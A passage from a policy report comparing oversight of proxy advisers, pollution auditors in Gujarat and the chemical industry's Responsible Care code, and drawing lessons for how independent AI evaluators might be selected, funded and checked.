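EU law supports the code but doesn't require anyone to sign it. Under the revised Shareholder Rights Directive, a proxy adviser must publicly name the code of conduct it applies and report on how it applies it. An adviser that applies no code must explain why. One that departs from part of its code must say which part, give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. The listing rule works in roughly the same way for British companies, requiring them to explain departures from their code but not to follow it.

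In a 2015 review, ESMA found that most of the industry had signed the principles, but it was less satisfied with how the signatories ran the code after publishing it. ESMA also pressed for an independent body to test compliance, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Independent Report on Proxy Voting Advisory Firm Best Practices* (2021). The signatories set up such a body in July 2020.

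### The oversight committee

The committee has an independent chair and places for six representatives of investors, three of listed companies and two academics. Every year it reads a compliance statement from each of the five signatories: ISS, Glass Lewis, Minerva, PIRC and EOS at Federated Hermes. The latest statement from ISS is 53 pages long. One of the academics, Anna Tilba, compares the statements and drafts a letter to each adviser with comments and recommendations. The full committee approves the letters, which are confidential, and publishes its general findings in an annual report.

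Signatories pay the committee's costs, which were just under €50,000 in the year to June 2025, and Glass Lewis lends it an administrator. Members work unpaid, and signatories' staff can't attend its meetings. Since 2022 the committee has chosen its own members, though signatories can raise concerns about candidates. These rules are decent safeguards for a body with such a small budget.

The rules on what the chair may say, which appear in full in the committee's annual report, are much worse. The chair must get the signatories' approval before speaking to the press, and any signatory can object within 48 hours. The chair must also consult them before approaching a regulator. If the committee wanted to criticise an adviser in a newspaper, that adviser could therefore block the criticism, much as Anthropic could have vetoed METR's spring review. The committee can still publish its annual report.

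BPP Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) found all five advisers compliant with all three principles. That verdict depends on what the advisers wrote. Like IOSCO's reviewers of rating agencies, the committee reads documents and doesn't inspect the work behind them. Its requests for better disclosure, some of which go back to its first year, are more informative:

| What the committee asked for | What the advisers did |
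|---|---|
| Explain how to complain, including to the committee itself | No 2020 statement mentioned the committee. One did for 2021 and at least two for 2022. All five now explain the group's complaints procedure |
| Explain how teams of analysts are organised | Some gave more detail, but the committee was still asking in 2025 |
| Disclose sources of revenue | Reporting in 2025 was "broadly the same as last year" |
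| Submit statements in April or May | Agreed in 2023, but some advisers wanted to include the latest voting season, and two submitted in late June 2025 |
| Describe what they changed because of the principles | All five did, some of them only in confidential letters |

The improvement in how signatories describe their complaints procedures is the best evidence that having somebody read the statements helps. The committee noticed a specific omission and asked for it to be filled in successive years, and eventually every signatory did so. No regulator required this change. It also took little work, since each adviser only had to add a section describing a procedure that already existed.

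Other requests have gone less well. The CHRO Association noted that the committee asked in its first report, in 2021, whether advisers organised their analysts by country or by industry and how they made sure the analysts had enough expertise. In 2025 the committee was asking nearly the same questions. The BPP Oversight Committee's press release *Proxy voting advisory firms continue to improve best practice principle disclosures* (2023) also listed research capacity among the subjects that needed work, along with quality assurance, conflicts of interest and complaints.

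The most serious gap is that the guidance lists consulting as a possible conflict of interest but doesn't call for advisers to disclose how much they earn from it. An adviser can therefore comply without revealing the amount. Investors would read an adviser's advice on companies differently if they knew that consulting for those companies brought in 30% of its income rather than 2%. IOSCO's code for rating agencies is stricter, and says an agency should disclose how its other fees compare with its rating fees. The committee may suggest changes to the principles, but the signatories haven't revised them since 2019.

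Some published numbers are also hard to compare. Glass Lewis reported 30,896 research reports and about 445 professionals in 2024, or about 70 reports each. The ISS figure is 120 meetings for each member of its research staff, whereas the Glass Lewis count may include other employees. A committee that already compares the statements could ask every firm to count staff the same way.

### Complaints and expulsion

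A company that thinks an adviser has broken the principles must first complain to the adviser. If it gets no reply within 30 days, or a reply that doesn't comply with the principles, it can take the complaint to the group of signatories, where the accused adviser can present its case but takes no part in the decision. The last stage is the oversight committee, which mainly checks whether the adviser followed its own complaints procedure. It doesn't decide whether a report was accurate or a recommendation sensible.

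The committee has reported one formal complaint against an adviser, which a company made in January 2022. The company alleged poor research, inadequate access to the adviser's analysis, and poor complaint handling and communication. The committee reviewed the adviser's responses and, within two months, found no breach. However, it told the adviser to substantially clarify its policy on when companies may see reports about them. It named neither the company nor the adviser, so investors don't know whose policy was unclear.

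The committee received no complaints in the next three years. It seems unlikely that this was only because companies had little to complain about. In the committee's 2021 survey, which had few responses, companies were less satisfied than investors and worried most about accuracy, research methods and communication. The committee won't rule on accuracy. A company that finds a wrong figure in a report two weeks before its annual meeting also needs it corrected before the meeting, so a confidential finding two months later wouldn't help.

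Until September 2025 the committee had no detailed procedure for dealing with an adviser that ignored it. Its new one is very patient:

1. The committee raises the problem in confidence and allows up to a year to fix it.
2. It sends a final notice, and the adviser has 25 working days to say whether it will act.
3. An adviser that agrees to act goes into a "monitoring scheme" until its next annual statement. If it can't comply by then, it should explain why in that statement.
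4. If it doesn't, the committee's annual report mentions that an unnamed signatory has a problem.
5. If all this fails, the committee recommends expulsion. The signatories decide by majority vote and must announce the decision and the adviser's name.

An adviser could therefore ignore the committee for about two years before the committee or the group named it. The other advisers would then vote on whether to expel a competitor, and the protocol doesn't say whether the accused adviser can vote too. The duty to publish the adviser's name even if the vote fails is a good rule, because it stops the signatories from quietly protecting one of their own.

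An expelled adviser could keep working, but EU law would still require it to name a code or explain why it had none, which might embarrass it. Proxinvest, a French adviser, left the group in 2022 over the cost and said it would keep following the principles, according to the BPP Independent Oversight Committee's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). Glass Lewis bought Proxinvest later that year. The case shows that leaving is easy, but it is little evidence of how clients would treat an adviser that the group had expelled.

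### What regulators made of it

ESMA reviewed the arrangement in 2023 and recommended keeping it, though it suggested further changes. It judged the framework robust overall and its application "gradually improving", and thought self-regulation had helped to avoid raising barriers to entry in a trade with few firms. ESMA now licenses ESG raters, so European regulators evidently have no general preference for codes or for licences.

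The committee's reading probably helped the advisers' case, because it gave ESMA a yearly record of what had improved. It would be going too far to say that ESG raters got a licence because nobody read their statements. The Commission was already worried about misleading claims in sustainable finance, and the EU had no ESG rating code with a comparable record to review. (The committee's report also cites an empirical study as evidence of progress. The study's two authors are its chair and Tilba, who reviews the statements.)

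In the United States, the SEC cited the committee's monitoring when it stepped back from broad rules for proxy advisers in 2021 and 2022, but that protection didn't last. According to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025, focused on their ESG recommendations. A month later President Trump ordered the SEC to consider whether advisers should register as investment advisers. The firms have won in court, including a July 2025 ruling that their advice is not a "solicitation" under securities law. Their critics object mainly to how much influence two firms have and what they recommend, so a code about disclosure and conflicts of interest can't satisfy them.

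### Reading the explanations

Japan's FSA publishes the names of ESG raters that have endorsed its code, but leaves investors to read the explanations. The proxy advisers' committee reads every explanation and publishes an opinion. Judging by the complaints sections, the committee's approach produces better statements. The FSA could adopt it without new legislation by reviewing a sample of explanations each year, as Britain's Financial Reporting Council does with listed companies.

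The committee's opinion is still of limited use to someone choosing an adviser. In its annual report, the committee names advisers when it praises them but usually asks for improvements from signatories in general, and it puts specific criticisms in confidential letters. All five signatories are graded "compliant", so investors can't use the grades to choose between them. Clients of American audit firms seem to have reacted to peer reviews partly because some firms got worse grades than others.

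Publishing the letters a year after sending them would fix much of this. Advisers would have time to correct faults in private, and investors could then see which advisers had done so. The committee might write blander letters for publication, but it could instead publish only a table of its requests and whether each adviser had met them.

AI evaluators could afford a similar committee. At about €10,000 per signatory, it would cost the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum roughly €120,000 a year, though it would probably have to review only a sample of their AEF-1 checklists. The committee should be free to talk to journalists and regulators without asking the evaluators first. A foundation that funds evaluators could pay for it, but the committee should then also ask about the foundation's holdings in AI developers.

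## Two field studies: pollution auditors in Gujarat and the Responsible Care code

Pollution is easier to check than an ESG rating or a proxy adviser's recommendation, which nobody can say for certain was right, because a second person can repeat the measurement at the same chimney or drain. Researchers in India used repeat measurements to test whether officially approved auditors told the truth. Others used American emissions records to test whether chemical companies polluted less after adopting a voluntary code.

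### Approved auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required industrial plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit to its Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the Board.

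Only approved firms could do these audits. The regulator certified each four-member team, which had to include people with relevant science and engineering degrees, and recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. If a firm filed inaccurate reports, the regulator could withdraw its certification and void its reports on other plants. In this report's terms, this was a licence, with stricter conditions than AI evaluators face anywhere today.

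The audit scheme in Gujarat didn't produce honest reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants that disclosed a price paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates, because hardly anyone checked their work, but they could easily lose a client by reporting too much pollution.

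### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

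1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

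Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in each group:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the legal limit (all pollutants) | 29% | About 5% |
| Reported as just below the limit (airborne particles) | 73% | 39% |
| Actually just below the limit (airborne particles) | 19% | 14% |

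"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have favoured this range because such readings met the limit without looking suspiciously low. These auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Under the new system, auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found, so some false reporting continued.

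Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest firms. This result also suggests that removing a few bad firms from the regulator's list would have achieved little, because their replacements would have had the same reasons to please their clients.

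Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increased the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

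An honest report was riskiest for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. AI evaluators' reports rarely go to anyone with that kind of power, so changing who pays the evaluators might make their reports more honest without making AI systems safer.

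### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment tested all four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. But every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could explain some of the rise.

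Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform would have been weak on its own. An auditor with higher pay but no checks could keep the money or pass some of it back to the client. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought an auditor more business, even with some repeat measurements. With random assignment but no adequate fee, auditors couldn't have paid for the laboratory tests. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A reformer who can introduce only random assignment shouldn't expect the full effect.

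The experiment relied on an existing law that required audits. Even so, between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or said they weren't eligible, and others accepted the risk of a penalty. The two-year trial was also too short to show whether the engineering colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

AI evaluations would be harder to check than pollution audits. A second team could repeat a fifth of an evaluator's tests if the developer kept the same model version and gave the team the same access. But a conclusion such as "the risk of sabotage is very low" depends on judgement, and a second team could disagree with it in good faith. A reviewer of such a conclusion could check only whether the evidence supports it. A bonus for matching the second team would also encourage evaluators to guess what others would say.

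Random assignment also requires several competent auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working at these plants in 2009, and they did broadly similar work. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, so a biosecurity group, for example, can't take over a test of hacking ability. Learning how a developer works also takes time, as the Hugging Face investigators found. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a client's books, and assignments of that length would probably suit embedded evaluators too.

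### The Responsible Care code

The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, had no outside auditors for its first decade. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one company hurt more careful companies too. Jennifer Nash notes in a review of environmental codes that trade associations have tended to impose them in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

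Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the code specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

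Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the code. It relied instead on advice and on embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

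### Who joined and whether they improved

A code that nobody enforces can attract the companies least likely to follow it, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a clean company and 5 to a dirty one, which has more criticism to deflect. Dues cost 1. The clean company already meets the code, while the dirty one would have to spend 6 to meet it. If the association enforces the code, the dirty company would spend 7 in total for something worth 5, so it stays out. Without enforcement, it can join for 1 and change nothing. Outsiders then learn little from a company's membership, so membership becomes worth less to the clean company too.

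Adverse selection concerns who joins, and moral hazard is the risk that members make less effort once they have the badge. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discusses both, along with free riding by companies that benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing their share.

King and Lenox looked for both problems in official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care in 1990 if they were larger, better known, more specialised in chemicals, or dirtier than others in the same line of business. The last finding fits adverse selection, though members may also have looked dirtier because they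 reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

In their main comparison, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that second test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code had made members worse, and more confident that it hadn't made them better. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, so a trade association could have pointed to a large improvement that its code had not caused.

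In *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), Jennifer Nash and Michael Lenox compared four trade associations' programmes and concluded that a real threat of expulsion helps keep dirtier companies from joining. A comparison of only four programmes can't rule out other differences between the industries as the explanation, but the result is what one would expect from the example above.

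Chemical companies disputed the criticism. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative replied that a world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. That was a poor answer to a study of emissions. More relevantly, the representative also said that the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added outside verification for security.

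Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to separate the code's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. A company joins for all its plants at once, so conditions at one plant can influence whether the others belong. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. But that pressure shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. The researchers could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to estimate how membership affected a plant's pollution.

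They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up another, which seems doubtful for plants that make similar products. In the draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, most results showed no average effect and only some showed an increase. It seems safer to conclude that the code didn't reduce pollution than to rely on the 15.9% figure.

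The code may have worked better for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists studied chemical plant accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found that membership reduced the number of such accidents. Unlike routine pollution, serious accidents are hard to hide and cost the company itself a lot of money. A voluntary code is more likely to work where members already have a reason to do what it asks and mainly need to learn how.

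### Outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that every member would have to get its management system certified by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. If so, critics got an industry to strengthen its own code without a new law.

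The effect on pollution is less encouraging. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' air emissions with those of other chemical plants between 1995 and 2010. Emissions fell in both groups, but members' emissions didn't fall significantly faster after certification began, and they stayed higher than non-members' throughout. The paper is a preliminary draft and covers only air pollution.

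The result may be explained by the certifiers' task, which was to check that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that it met any particular level of emissions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation for AI developers. The law had also come to cover most of the original Responsible Care activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to an estimate cited by Vidovic and colleagues. Certifying a management system can still be useful, though. Two of the better studies they review found that plants certified under ISO 14001, a similar environmental standard, cut their pollution more than uncertified plants did.

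King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members run American nuclear plants. The institute inspects its members, and it had twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An industry body without legal powers can therefore be strict if it is willing to report a member to someone who has them. The AI Evaluator Forum could promise to refer a false AEF-1 declaration to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general.

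AEF-1 is less exposed to adverse selection than Responsible Care was, because evaluators publish a checklist for each evaluation instead of sending a private assessment to a trade association. But the evaluators whose independence is most in doubt still have the most to gain from claiming to follow AEF-1.

### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

The Gujarat results support proposals to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and evaluators. Developers could agree to use one without any new law. The clearinghouse would have to choose the evaluator itself, because if it only listed qualified evaluators and let the developer choose, it would repeat Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose from the regulator's list.

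Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund that would both select and pay evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They also propose rotating evaluators who work with a single developer and setting up a protected channel for reporting interference.

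Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale, into a mandatory fund run by an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators govern. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, so a careless evaluator couldn't win by being cheap. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose the replacement.

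The administrator would pay for completed stages of work without needing to see the findings. Evaluators would get no more money for a favourable report or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

| Feature of the Gujarat experiment | Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|
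| Someone else chooses the auditor | The fund chooses | A committee chooses, by competition or rotation |
| Central pool pays | Yes, from voluntary contributions | Yes, from compulsory fees |
| Random repeat checks | None proposed | Reviews of randomly chosen evaluations, and money for repeating tests |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No | No, but the quality of past work affects future assignments |

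The mandatory fund is closer to what worked in Gujarat. Its main weakness is that evaluators would depend on one administrator for much of their income. They would no longer need to please developers but might avoid findings or methods that the committee disliked. Grants from other sources would help, as would publishing the committee's reasons for each choice. The plan also needs several institutions that don't yet exist, so it would take years to set up.

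A voluntary fund could start much sooner because it wouldn't need a statute. Developers could sign contracts to pay into it, accept whichever evaluator it assigned and allow a second team to repeat some of the tests. They could also agree to binding arbitration of disputes over access. They would need advice on antitrust law because they compete with each other.

Keeping the developers in the fund would be difficult. If four developers paid equal shares and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. Its managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. If developers paid several years in advance, the threat would be weaker. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust meant to last six years. But Kalkar and colleagues point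 out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

Only a law can make an unwilling developer pay, accept an assigned evaluator or hand over confidential evidence. If adverse selection works as it did in Responsible Care, a voluntary fund might attract a developer that wanted good publicity and planned to leave before an unfavourable report. A law could also stop a developer from meeting its audit duty with a friendlier report bought elsewhere.

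Illinois already mandates audits, which is part of such a law. Legislators could keep that mandate and amend the act so that a public body or an independent fund assigns the auditor and collects the fee. They would also need to pay for repeat checks, because nobody knows whether assignment and pooled payment would have been enough in Gujarat without those checks.
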